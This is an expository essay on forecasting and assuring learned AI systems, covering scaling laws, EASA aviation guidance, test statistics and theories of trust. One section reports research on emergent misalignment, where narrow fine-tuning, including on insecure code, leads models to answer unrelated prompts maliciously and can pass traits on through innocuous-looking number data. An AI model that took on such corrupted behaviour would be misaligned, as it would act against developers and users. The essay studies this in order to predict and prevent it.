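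Predictions were less reliable for the strongest systems than the averages suggest. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, the AUROC fell from 0.853 on known tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the collection contained too few very hard questions to show where the best models fail, and that broader training data would help. All 15 models date from January 2025 or earlier, and stronger models would presumably need even harder questions. The tests measured only whether answers were correct, so they don't show that safety is equally predictable.

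Two later papers extend the approach. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) recalibrates the scales against the estimated share of the world's population that would answer each question correctly. This would give the levels a meaning outside the rubrics, but the estimates rely on a language model to adjust results from the groups who took the tests. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) adds measures of propensities, or what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. It also uses the demand ratings to predict the risk of a bad answer before the model writes it.

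Other evidence suggests that broad scales will miss some of the variation in a model's performance. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* found that performance varied widely even between prediction tasks on the same data set. A model that predicts people's answers to some survey questions well may therefore do badly on others, so a developer has to test each use separately.

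### Scaling laws and sudden abilities

Companies also want forecasts about models that don't exist yet, since pretraining a large language model is extremely expensive. The training objective has turned out to be easy to forecast. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss on unseen text follows a power law in the amount of computation used for training, roughly

L = a · C⁻ᵇ

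where L is the loss, C is the computation, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. Similar laws hold for the number of parameters and the amount of text. If b is 0.05, for example, ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or about 0.89. A loss of 3.00 would fall to about 2.67, and another tenfold increase would lower it to about 2.38.

This is a striking success for prediction in self-supervised learning, but the loss doesn't show which tasks the model will be able to do.

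Specific abilities have been harder to predict. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described many tasks on which small models did no better than chance while larger ones suddenly did well. They called such abilities "emergent" because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tasks.

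Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises steadily, the score looks like this:

| Each token right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

A researcher who scores only whole answers sees almost no improvement and then a rapid rise, whereas scoring individual tokens would have shown gradual improvement that she could have extrapolated.

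The reply shows that a sudden jump in a score needn't come from a sudden change in the model. The jump still matters, because someone who asks for a ten-digit number needs all ten digits. To forecast when a future model will be useful, a company needs a measure that improves smoothly and must know how that measure relates to the result it cares about. It should choose the measure before it sees the larger model's results. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* warns that researchers could otherwise keep changing their variables until they find something predictable.

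Extrapolating benchmark scores from smaller models has since become popular, and researchers now debate how well particular forecasts work rather than whether abilities emerge. In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues described a difficulty specific to multiple-choice tests. The score depends partly on how much probability a model gives to the wrong options, which is hard to extrapolate even if the probability of the right option changes smoothly.

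In the work on demand ratings, success rates fell smoothly as questions became more demanding, which supports the view that models improve gradually. If a benchmark's questions all have about the same demands, a model that improves gradually could still seem to master the benchmark suddenly.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that language models they had fine-tuned on code with security holes unexpectedly began to misbehave on requests unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against what developers and users want.

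The fine-tuning was supervised, because each example paired a request with the answer the model was to learn, so the result does not come from unsupervised learning alone. But the labels covered only code and did not specify how the models should respond when a user asked for advice about something else. The models had learned most of their other behaviour earlier, largely in self-supervised pretraining.

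Experts don't seem to have expected emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) calls it surprising, and *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) says earlier work often described it as unexpected. Both papers were written after the effect was discovered, so they are weaker evidence of what experts believed than forecasts made beforehand would be.

Other researchers have produced the effect with different data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models fine-tuned narrowly on medicine, finance and sports. On 168 prompts outside those subjects, 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of their answers were misaligned. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) found lower rates, 5.9% and 4.5%, after fine-tuning on unusual preferences about aesthetics and toilet humour, with no malicious content. An earlier experiment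 with deliberately misaligned code had produced 4.0%. The studies used different models and prompts, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but a small effect may not require harmful examples.

Researchers disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) similarly considers whether part of the effect is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old behaviour while learning something new. Another view is that the model takes on a generally malicious persona.

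*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* rejects the persona account and argues that the effect is predictable. The closer a new prompt lay to the average of the fine-tuning examples in the original model's internal representations, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data set. This helps a developer forecast which prompts will bring out the problem in a model that has it, but the developer would also want to know before training whether a data set will cause it.

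In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark of over 5,000 questions, each asking whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular data set will significantly increase a particular fault, such as flattery or deception. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 data sets and measured 16 faults with multiple-choice questions that each had one misaligned answer. They kept the five most capable models and some of the data sets for the final test, to imitate a forecast about a future system.

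Leading language models did badly when simply shown part of the data and asked for a forecast, with AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.65. On a test with equal numbers of yes and no answers, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%. Models that forecast the effects of their own fine-tuning did worse than chance.

A more structured method did better. One language model searched the data set for corrupting patterns, and another rated how coherently they pushed towards each fault. The method also used the highest rating to estimate how broadly the data would corrupt the model. A simple statistical formula combined each fault's rating and the highest rating with how often the fault had appeared in earlier experiments and how often the model showed it before fine-tuning. This forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.801 and a Brier score of 0.134. About 22% of the test cases had the fault,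 so always predicting 22% would have given a Brier score of 0.22 × 0.78 ≈ 0.172. The forecaster was therefore clearly better than the base rate, but far from certain about individual cases.

It is also unclear how well the result carries over to ordinary use. When Chen and colleagues used the forecaster's signals to remove suspicious examples from a real training set, the resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but an audit of how they behaved in open-ended conversations showed little advantage over training on all the data.

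Some training data may corrupt a model without containing anything a forecaster could recognise as corrupting. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence that contained a number with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned, although a person reading the data would have found only harmless numbers.

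## Checking a learned system without a complete specification

Developers have to check the finished system, not just its training data, because even data that looks harmless can corrupt a model. They normally check it against a specification, which is written before testing and states what the system should and should not do.

Engineers divide this work into verification, which checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation, which checks whether it serves its purpose. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sums these up as "Did we build the item right?" and "Did we build the right item?" Suppose a specification requires a warning to sound if an aircraft descends below 500 feet with its wheels up. Engineers verify the program by checking that the warning sounds at that height. If pilots in a simulator then find that 500 feet is too late to react, the program has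 passed verification but failed validation.

Both checks are harder when a system learns without labels. For example, an airline might train an anomaly detector on unlabelled vibration readings from thousands of flights to get early warning of engine faults. Its engineers could specify that the detector must flag the 1% of flights whose readings lie furthest from the stored ones. They can verify this by recalculating the distances, but a flight may be unusual only because it had a new type of sensor. They could instead specify that the detector must flag engines that will develop a fault within 50 flights. This is what the airline wants, but the training data contain no record of faults to check it against.

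To validate the detector, the airline could open the engines it flags and count the false alarms. That count wouldn't include the faults the detector missed, so mechanics would also have to open some engines it passed. If one in 1,000 of those has a fault, a random sample of 300 will contain no faulty engine about 74% of the time. Like the astronomers looking for new groups of stars, the airline may also hope to find kinds of fault it can't list in advance.

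### What failure-free tests establish

Suppose the airline has settled what counts as a failure and the system then passes n independent trials without one. If the true chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence reject any value of p that would make the record less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't reject satisfies

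(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, they can therefore say that the failure rate is probably below 1%.

The usual target for the most serious failures of large passenger aircraft is less than one per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need over 340 years. If one failure occurred during testing, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

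The trials also have to be independent. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 10,000 in under six minutes, but 10,000 pictures of one landing are much weaker evidence than pictures of 10,000 landings. The result also holds only for conditions like those in the tests. If a system passes 3,000 landings, the overall failure rate is probably below 0.1%. But if only 30 of those landings were in snow, the failure rate in snow could still be about 10%.

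Regulators judge ordinary aircraft software largely by how engineers develop it, and don't expect anyone to test it for three billion hours. Engineers write detailed requirements, trace each part of the program to a requirement and test it against that requirement. They can trace much less of a trained network this way, because no engineer chose its individual weights to meet particular requirements.

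### What a proof about a network covers

Formal verification can establish more than testing in one respect, because it proves that a property holds for every input in a defined region. Suppose a very small network compares readings x₁ and x₂ from two engine sensors and computes

score = 2 · max(0, x₁ − x₂) + 3 · max(0, x₂ − x₁)

The system raises an alarm if the score exceeds 2. An engineer wants to prove that it won't raise one while x₁ is between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ is between 0.4 and 0.6. In that region, x₁ − x₂ is always between 0.3 and 0.7, so the second term is zero and the score is between 0.6 and 1.4, which is below the threshold. The proof covers infinitely many pairs of readings, which a finite set of tests can't do.

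Larger networks are harder to check. Whenever a unit could be either on or off within the region, a program that computes an exact answer may have to consider both cases. With 100 such units, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Faster methods calculate only a range of possible values for each unit, but the ranges can become too wide to prove anything.

The property also has to be stated in terms of the network's inputs and outputs. This is practical if the inputs are a few measurements such as speed and distance, but nobody can write an exact formula for the pixel values that make up a runway. Engineers therefore often prove that a classifier's answer will stay the same if every pixel in a particular picture changes by at most, say, 1%. Falling snow changes the picture far more than that, so the proof doesn't cover it. The proof also doesn't show that the original answer was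 right, since a classifier can mistake a road for a runway and keep making the same mistake when the pixels change slightly. EASA calls formal methods promising but notes that they currently seem limited to local evaluations.

An engineer could prove that, in a network trained without labels, small changes to an X-ray change its representation only slightly. This could be true even if the representation mainly encoded a stamp in the corner of the image. To rule that out, she would have to specify which pixels belong to the lungs and which to the stamp, and the training data don't contain this information.

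### Learning assurance in aviation

In 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which adapts the traditional development process to systems that learn from data. It calls the result "learning assurance". This means planned work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the system meets its requirements and copes with new data and difficult conditions. The main steps are:

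1. Engineers write requirements for the learned component, its data and the conditions in which it will operate.
2. They collect and prepare the data and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They choose a model, a training method and measures of success. They then train the model, using the validation set to compare versions.
4. They evaluate the trained model on the test set and check its stability and its behaviour in adverse conditions.
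5. They convert the model to run on the intended hardware and test it again there.
6. They check that the earlier checks were complete, and verify the original requirements on the whole system.

EASA draws these steps as a W, adapted from the V-shaped diagram of conventional development. Engineers often have to go back to earlier steps. If they change a model because of its test results, the same test set no longer gives an independent estimate of its performance, so they may need a new one. For example, if 20 versions all have a true accuracy of 90% and each is tested separately on 100 examples, the best will score about 95% by luck.

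EASA also wants developers to study how much the trained model changes when they alter some training examples or start from different random weights. This could expose the kind of variation that D'Amour and colleagues found among retrained copies of one network.

#### The operating domain

Developers must also define an "operational design domain", the conditions in which the learned component is supposed to work. It resembles the validity envelope, except that developers set the domain as a requirement, while a predictor estimates the envelope from results. For a landing camera, the domain might limit altitude, weather, brightness and the blur caused by vibration. These limits can depend on one another, so the camera might be allowed to operate in rain by day but not at night.

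The developers then have to show that their data cover this domain. One method in EASA's paper divides the range of each condition into intervals and counts the examples in every combination of intervals. Ten conditions with five intervals each give 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, combinations. When confirming that testing is complete, EASA asks for coverage of all pairs of conditions. In this example there are 45 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 in total. This is much more practical, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are present at once, such as low sun, a wet runway and a blurred lens.

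Some relevant conditions may be missing from the list. EASA acknowledges that nobody can codify every background in a picture. It expects the domain to be harder to define in unsupervised learning, partly because there are no labelled data to help identify the relevant conditions. A developer may discover only after training that the engine detector reacts to the type of sensor, and then have to add sensor type to the domain.

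#### Labels for the test set

For unsupervised learning, EASA requires labels only in the test set. The airline could train its detector on unlabelled flights, but it would need a separate set of flights in which experts had marked the faulty engines according to written rules. Those rules supply part of the missing specification and define "failure" and "error rate", so the airline can use the 3/n rule. But the test doesn't measure how well the detector finds faults that the experts don't know how to recognise, and those may be the faults for which it is most valuable.

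EASA also suggests an indirect approach, in which developers label all the data and train a supervised model that mirrors the unsupervised one, then use it to help meet some of the requirements. This gives them more to measure, but they still have to show that the two models behave alike. The models could agree on ordinary flights but differ on a rare fault.

Another requirement is to estimate how much worse a model could perform in operation than in development. One formula in the paper, from statistical learning theory, is

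gap < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

where N is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and d measures how flexible the family of models is. With d = 10, N = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the gap is less than 0.032, or about three percentage points. If d and N are both one million, the limit is about 83 percentage points, which is useless. Bringing it back to three points would take roughly ten billion examples. EASA says that such bounds are often too loose for large neural networks unless developers have an unreasonable amount of training data.

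The formula has a further problem in unsupervised learning, because the gap compares error rates and the training set has no answers from which to calculate one. Developers could apply a similar bound to the training objective, but that wouldn't show whether the detector finds faults. They can instead estimate the error rate from the labelled test set. With 10,000 independent test flights, a standard bound puts the measured error rate within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence, however complicated the model is. This again assumes that later flights resemble the test flights.

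Because of these difficulties, EASA plans to begin with low-risk uses. Aircraft components have assurance levels based on the effects of a failure, from A (potentially catastrophic) through D (minor) to E (none). EASA will initially exclude learned components at levels A and B, and for unsupervised learning it will accept only level D. A detector that only suggests extra engine inspections might qualify for level D, but one that replaces scheduled inspections could need a higher level.

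### Showing that a system does nothing unintended

Engineers want an aircraft system to meet its requirements and have no unintended behaviour that could cause harm. In conventional software, they can look for code that serves no requirement and remove it. Each weight in a neural network usually contributes to many behaviours, so engineers can't remove unintended behaviour in the same way.

EASA asks for indirect evidence instead. Developers have to confirm that their data and tests cover the operating domain, and justify any discrepancies in the results. They also have to use explanations to strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, detect remaining bias and support the claim that there is no unintended behaviour. Suitable methods include heat maps and finding the inputs that activate parts of a network most strongly. EASA presents these only as examples because research is still developing,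 and acknowledges that its process may not make a complex network transparent enough.

These explanations are for developers, certification authorities and accident investigators. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics need a different kind. EASA wants explanations for these users to be clear, relevant to the task and available at the right time. For example, a system that can lower an aircraft's wheels by itself should inform the crew beforehand, because lowering them affects how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, a pilot may have time for only a few words, so a weight-by-weight account of the model would be no use to her. An engineer couldn't use such a short explanation of one action to find a hidden behaviour elsewhere in the model.

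The problem is especially difficult when a company reuses someone else's trained model. EASA requires the company to analyse which of the model's functions it won't use and prepare to deactivate them. The company could do this in an ordinary program by switching off listed features, but no one has a complete list of what a large pretrained network can do. Even a known function may be hard to remove without damaging others. Kauffmann and colleagues caused such damage in CLIP when they removed too many of its text-sensitive feature maps.

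US defence testing guidance also calls for insight into how a system makes decisions. Testers who treat it as a black box have little basis for predicting how it will behave in untested cases. Suppose a system correctly identifies vehicles in 500 desert trials. It may also work on grass if it relies on the vehicles' shape, but it probably won't if it relies on the contrast between dark vehicles and pale sand. Testers can't tell from the correct answers alone which of these the system used, so they need to find out.

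Explaining a system's behavior doesn't remove the need for trials, because the explanation may misrepresent how the system works. But it can help testers choose better trials, such as photographing dark vehicles against dark ground. A civil aviation authority can limit a system to the conditions in which its developers tested it. This is harder with a military system, because an opponent may deliberately create unfamiliar conditions.

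### Where the European rules stand

EASA's concept paper is guidance, and its foreword says that it isn't yet definitive. EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects, but companies need formal rules to know exactly what they must do. EASA's rulemaking task RMT.0742 is meant to turn the guidance into those rules. The task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, connect it to the European Union's AI Act.

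The first proposal is Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and EASA intends the framework to support later use in other areas of aviation. The consultation was to last three months, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

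Comments on EASA's proposed specifications closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to those comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

The guidance has meanwhile moved ahead of the rules. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment, with the consultation ending on 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge (EASA, 2026). It also covers "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent during the operation.

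### Monitoring and fallback systems

Because tests before release can't cover everything, developers also monitor a system in use. EASA wants systems that can check whether their inputs remain inside the operating domain, their outputs stay within performance limits, and their confidence is high enough. Developers should record the results so that they can detect gradual changes and investigators can reconstruct what happened before an accident.

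EASA asks for checks on the distribution of inputs as well as their range. If an airline moves its aircraft to a hotter region, every temperature may still be within the permitted limits, but high temperatures will be much more common than in the training data. Checking both may still miss an important change. The resizing routine that hid defects from the factory detector could probably have passed a check on pixel brightness, because smoothing doesn't push pixels beyond their usual range.

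Monitors can also raise too many false alarms. Suppose inputs fall outside the domain on one flight in 1,000, and a monitor catches 95% of these flights but gives a false alarm on 1% of the others. In 1,000 flights, it will raise about one correct alarm and ten false ones. Staff may start to ignore the monitor. A monitor that looks for unusual inputs is often itself an anomaly detector trained without labels, so developers have to check it the same way as the system it protects.

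Detecting a problem helps only if something safer can take over. A landing system could hand control to the pilot, who climbs away and tries again. An engine detector could fall back on inspections at fixed intervals. A simple fallback is easier to verify, and it can limit the harm from behaviour that nobody predicted. EASA includes risk mitigation in its framework because developers may not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every other requirement.

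A second neural network is a weaker fallback than it may seem, because both networks can fail for the same reason. Suppose each network fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both networks will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. If just 1% of one network's failures also affect the other, both will fail together about once in ten million hours. Networks built on the same pretrained representation could easily share that many failures. A fallback that uses a different kind of sensor and a hand-written rule is less likely to fail when the network does.

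### Systems that keep learning

A test result applies to the version that developers tested. If a system changes its weights in use, later versions may behave differently. Suppose it learns once a day and passes 100 trials between updates. After 30 days it has passed 3,000 trials, but each version has passed only 100. The 3/n rule then gives an upper bound of about 3% on the current version's failure rate, not 0.1%. The older trials are still useful if the updates are small and engineers have separate evidence that the updates preserve the relevant behaviour. They need that evidence because an update that improves a network's performance in snow may make it worse in fog.

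Without labels, a system can also learn to accept the change it should detect. Suppose the engine detector compares each vibration reading with the average of the previous 30 flights and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds 5 units. A worn part makes the vibration rise by 0.2 units per flight. The average rises too, and the difference settles at 15.5 × 0.2 = 3.1 units, so the alarm never sounds, even after the vibration has risen by 60 units over 300 flights. A detector with a frozen reference value would have raised the alarm on the 26th flight. The updating detector might pass a test with sudden faults before release and then miss this gradual one.

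EASA doesn't currently accept systems that learn in operation, and developers must confirm that their systems can't do this. They can still collect new data, train a new version separately and test it before replacing the old one. Even an unchanged model may need new checks if its surroundings change. If a company moves an approved system to another airport, EASA expects the company to revise the operating domain, collect suitable data and repeat much of the testing.

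## Does trust require measurable predictability?

Aviation regulators ask for tests, operating limits and monitors because they want good reason to rely on systems that nobody can fully specify. Some writers claim more generally that nobody should trust an automated decision unless people can predict the system's behaviour to a measured degree.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

To rely on something is to act on the assumption that it will work. A mechanic relies on the engine detector if she skips an inspection because it raised no alarm. She may rely on it without trusting it, for example because her employer gives her no time to inspect the engine herself.

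The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in her 1986 article "Trust and Antitrust". For Baier, trusting someone means depending on their goodwill. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, could tell the time by his daily walk. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed their trust. A vibration detector has no goodwill, so in Baier's sense people can trust only those who built or approved it.

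Engineers usually mean something weaker by "trust". In a 2004 review of research on automation, John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. This definition covers machines, and trust in this sense often leads to reliance.

Trustworthiness is a property of the system, the extent to which it deserves trust. A mechanic can trust a bad detector and miss faults, or distrust a good one and open engines unnecessarily. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. A person's trust is warranted if there are good grounds for it, even if relying on the system turns out badly.

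### The argument and its supporters

The argument for measured predictability goes as follows:

1. Trust in a system is warranted only if there are good grounds for expecting how the system will behave.
2. If the system learned its behaviour from data, its developers' intentions are not good enough grounds, because training can produce behaviour that nobody intended.
3. The only other good grounds are measurements of how accurately people can predict the system's behaviour.
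4. Trust in a learned system is therefore warranted only if someone has measured its predictability.

In the popular essay *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works*, Bailey (2023) argues that trust depends on being able to anticipate what others will do. He imagines a self-driving car that must either hit a child or swerve and perhaps injure its passengers. A human driver could explain the choice afterwards, he says, but nobody can find the car's reasons by looking at its parameters. Bailey concludes that AI fails the "predictive requirement for trust". He adds that people expect others to act as they should, and that AI doesn't adjust its behaviour to ethical norms as people do.

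Bailey moves too quickly from saying that nobody can explain these systems to saying that nobody can predict them. We can predict that AlphaGo will beat a beginner even if we can't explain its moves. His point about norms also fits language models less well than it fits the car in his example, because companies train those models further on human ratings of their answers. That training doesn't guarantee good conduct, but it shapes the models' behaviour around what people approve of.

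*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes a more careful version of this argument. It treats predictability as a precondition for trust, liability, control, alignment and safety, and argues that researchers should put it ahead of performance. If a delivery robot fails to deliver a parcel, the paper is concerned mainly with whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, rather than whether they can explain it afterwards. People rarely trust AI the right amount because its mistakes are hard to foresee. Students who use a chatbot for homework, for example, would do better if they learned where it tends to fail and checked those answers themselves. Liability similarly depends on whether someone could have foreseen the harm by any available and diligent method, even if the designers didn't.

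The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has considered this question for weapons. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel (2020) summarises a widely held view that AI should do what people expect and do it "for intelligible reasons". This view requires more than the numbered argument does, because a system could be perfectly predictable for reasons that nobody understands. According to *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI*, the study also recommends standardized metrics for grading predictability and understandability.

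Such metrics couldn't give a weapon a single fixed score. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, note that predictability and understandability are not "static or universally measurable". Both depend on the surroundings and on how well the operators understand the system. A standard method of measurement could still be possible. Car makers use one for fuel consumption, although a car uses more fuel in a city than on a motorway.

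Earlier sections gave ample support for the second premise. The first and third are more open to dispute.

### Whether the person who trusts must be able to predict

Most airline passengers couldn't predict anything about an engine detector, but it seems reasonable for them to board the plane. Bran Knowles, a data scientist at Lancaster University, argues that the public can't judge the trustworthiness of individual AI systems and shouldn't have to. *Research explores promoting public trust in AI* (2021) reports that people only need to know that someone with the right skills is examining the systems and can impose sanctions if they cause harm or are likely to.

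This is a good objection to any version of the argument that requires each user to make her own forecast. The first premise avoids it because it requires only that good grounds exist, and an inspector may have them on the passengers' behalf. Sanctions work on the company, since a network with fixed weights doesn't become more careful when a fine is possible. An inspector who can't tell whether the detector works has no sound basis for deciding whether to impose a fine. Knowles's proposal therefore moves the need for evidence from the public to the overseers.

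It can also be sensible to trust someone without expecting good behaviour. A parent may lend a teenager the car partly because being trusted could make him more responsible. That reason can't justify trusting a frozen model, because its behaviour doesn't depend on whether anyone trusts it.

### Predictable harm and welcome surprises

If a credit-scoring program always refuses applicants from one part of a city, anyone who knows this can predict its decisions there perfectly, but the residents have no reason to trust it. This case does not refute the numbered argument, which requires only that predictability be necessary for trust, not sufficient.

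One reply is to include fairness in the forecast, so that a decision counts as a success only if it is both accurate and lawful. This helps, but somebody has to choose the measure. The bank may count a decision as a success if the borrower repays, while an applicant also cares whether she was treated like other people with the same finances. The same measurements could justify the bank's trust but not the applicant's. Bailey's requirement that a system should act as it ought to is meant to cover this, and forecasting cannot settle which standard is right.

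Some people also want a system to surprise them. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) asked 20 online workers what it means to feel able to predict an AI system. One worker mentioned racing games in which good computer opponents are hard to tell from people, and wrote that AI needs to be "just unpredictable enough". A chemist might similarly want a generative model to propose molecules she would never have thought of.

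This is compatible with the argument because, as with the marketing speech, people need to forecast only whether the outputs will be safe and good enough. But novelty makes such forecasts harder, because a predictor learns from past cases, and the more unusual a molecule is, the fewer similar ones there are in the records. Even if the predictor did well on ordinary proposals, the chemist may have to test the most interesting ones in the laboratory.

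### Reliability without explanation

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. In a 2019 article on medical AI, the philosopher Alex John London used such cases to argue that doctors often have better evidence that a treatment works than of how it works. He also argued that plausible theories about mechanisms have sometimes led doctors to use harmful treatments. On this view, a hospital should give more weight to careful tests of a diagnostic system's accuracy than to an explanation of its decisions.

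Juan Durán and Nico Formanek made a related argument in 2018 about computer simulations, which can involve too many steps for anyone to check. They hold that a scientist can justifiably believe a simulation's results if they come from a process that usually produces correct ones. Evidence that the process is reliable can include verification and validation, tests of how the results respond to small changes, the record of similar simulations, and expert knowledge.

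Both positions conflict with the demand for intelligible reasons. They also give reason to doubt the third premise, because a hospital can measure how often a system is right even if it cannot predict which answers will be wrong.

Whether users need to predict a system's individual mistakes before relying on it depends on the costs. Suppose a bank's scoring program makes a serious mistake in 1% of cases, each mistake costs €1,000, and a careful decision by staff costs €5. If nobody can predict where the mistakes will occur, the program costs an average of €10 per application, so it is cheaper for staff to decide every case. Now suppose a predictor can pick out 2% of applications that include all the mistakes. Staff can decide those and leave the rest to the program, which lowers the average cost to €0.10 and makes the program worth using. But if each mistake costs only €100, the program costs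 an average of €1 per application even without the predictor, and the bank can reasonably rely on it without knowing which decisions are wrong.

The third premise is therefore too strong if it requires forecasts of individual failures. Supporters of the argument could reply that a success rate is a forecast, though a crude one that gives every case the same probability. That reply is fair, but it weakens the conclusion. Trust would still require that someone has measured how often the system works, but the need for a finer forecast would depend on how harmful a failure would be and whether people can avoid it.

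### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should use models simple enough to read when making high-stakes decisions. She made the case in a 2018 preprint, *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, and in a 2019 journal article. *Interpretability in Machine learning from a Responsible AI perspective* (2022) cites the preprint. If a separate explanation agrees with a complicated model 90% of the time, it is wrong about one decision in ten, and a defendant can't tell whether it is wrong about her case.

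Rudin's best-known example is a short rule for predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On records from Florida, the rule was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula. A defendant can apply the rule herself and notice if a clerk has entered the wrong number of offences, an error that would be hard for her to find in COMPAS.

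Anyone can predict what the rule will forecast for a 19-year-old man without measuring anything, which seems to contradict the third premise. But researchers had to compare the forecasts with arrest records to learn how often they come true, because reading the rule doesn't show this. A readable model makes some errors easy to find and gives people a better chance to object to a decision, but it still needs testing.

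Rudin's advice is also easier to follow when each input means something on its own, as age and previous offences do to a judge. Many unsupervised systems take pixels, vibration readings or tokens, which mean little individually. For such data, a hospital or an airline may have to choose between a complicated model with good test results and no automated system.

### When measurements stop applying

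IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* notes that armies have traditionally judged mechanical weapons by their reliability, which they learn from testing and field use. Wear makes an old weapon less reliable, and testers can see this in its record. A learned system, however, may fail suddenly when its surroundings change, even if its record is excellent.

UNIDIR (2021) warns that autonomous systems can't be expected to perform in use exactly as they did in tests. It calls some of their failures "known unknowns" because people know that failures will happen but can't anticipate what they will be.

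Untested conditions limit how precisely tests can predict a system's success rate. Suppose a system succeeds in 99% of cases under the conditions in which its developers tested it, and 5% of its cases in use arise under other conditions. If it always fails in those cases, its overall success rate is 0.95 × 99%, or about 94%. If it always succeeds in them, the rate is about 99%. More tests under the same conditions can't narrow this range. They also can't establish the 5% figure, which has to come from knowledge of how people will use the system.

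Drug trials have a similar weakness, since a trial in adults doesn't show that a dose is safe for infants. But doctors know a good deal about how infants differ from adults, and that this difference matters. With a learned system, the important difference may be something nobody thought to record, such as the style of the annotations on an X-ray.

As with the factory detector, knowing what a system responds to can help people forecast how it will perform in untested conditions. *Predictability & understanding technology* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021), a podcast from the campaign group Article 36, discusses a weapon trained to recognise tanks. If nobody knows which features the weapon uses, an operator can say only that it will attack things that look like tanks in some abstract way.

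Explanations can therefore provide grounds for trust that past results can't, which is another reason to reject the third premise as it stands. But explanations need testing too. A better conclusion is that trust in a learned system is warranted only if someone has measured how well it works under stated conditions, and there is good reason to think either that people will use it under those conditions or that its success doesn't depend on them.

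### Feeling able to predict a system

A July 2026 paper by Schuff and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that long experience with a system can replace formal measurement. They developed a questionnaire for perceived predictability, which is how well users feel they can predict a system's behaviour, and compared the answers with how well people actually predicted it.

The researchers reduced 60 statements to 12 with the help of six experts and 25 online workers, then to six after a test with 200 more participants. Each participant in that test saw examples of how an imaginary system sorted coloured shapes into classes A and B. Some versions gave few examples, and in some the system sorted the same shape inconsistently. Both can leave people unable to predict a system, but more observation helps only when they have seen too few examples, not when the behaviour is partly random.

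People rate each of the six final statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give", from 1 to 7. The six ratings agreed closely with one another, and their average differed between versions of the system as expected. The differences between versions accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. The scores therefore reflect real differences in predictability, at least with abstract shapes.

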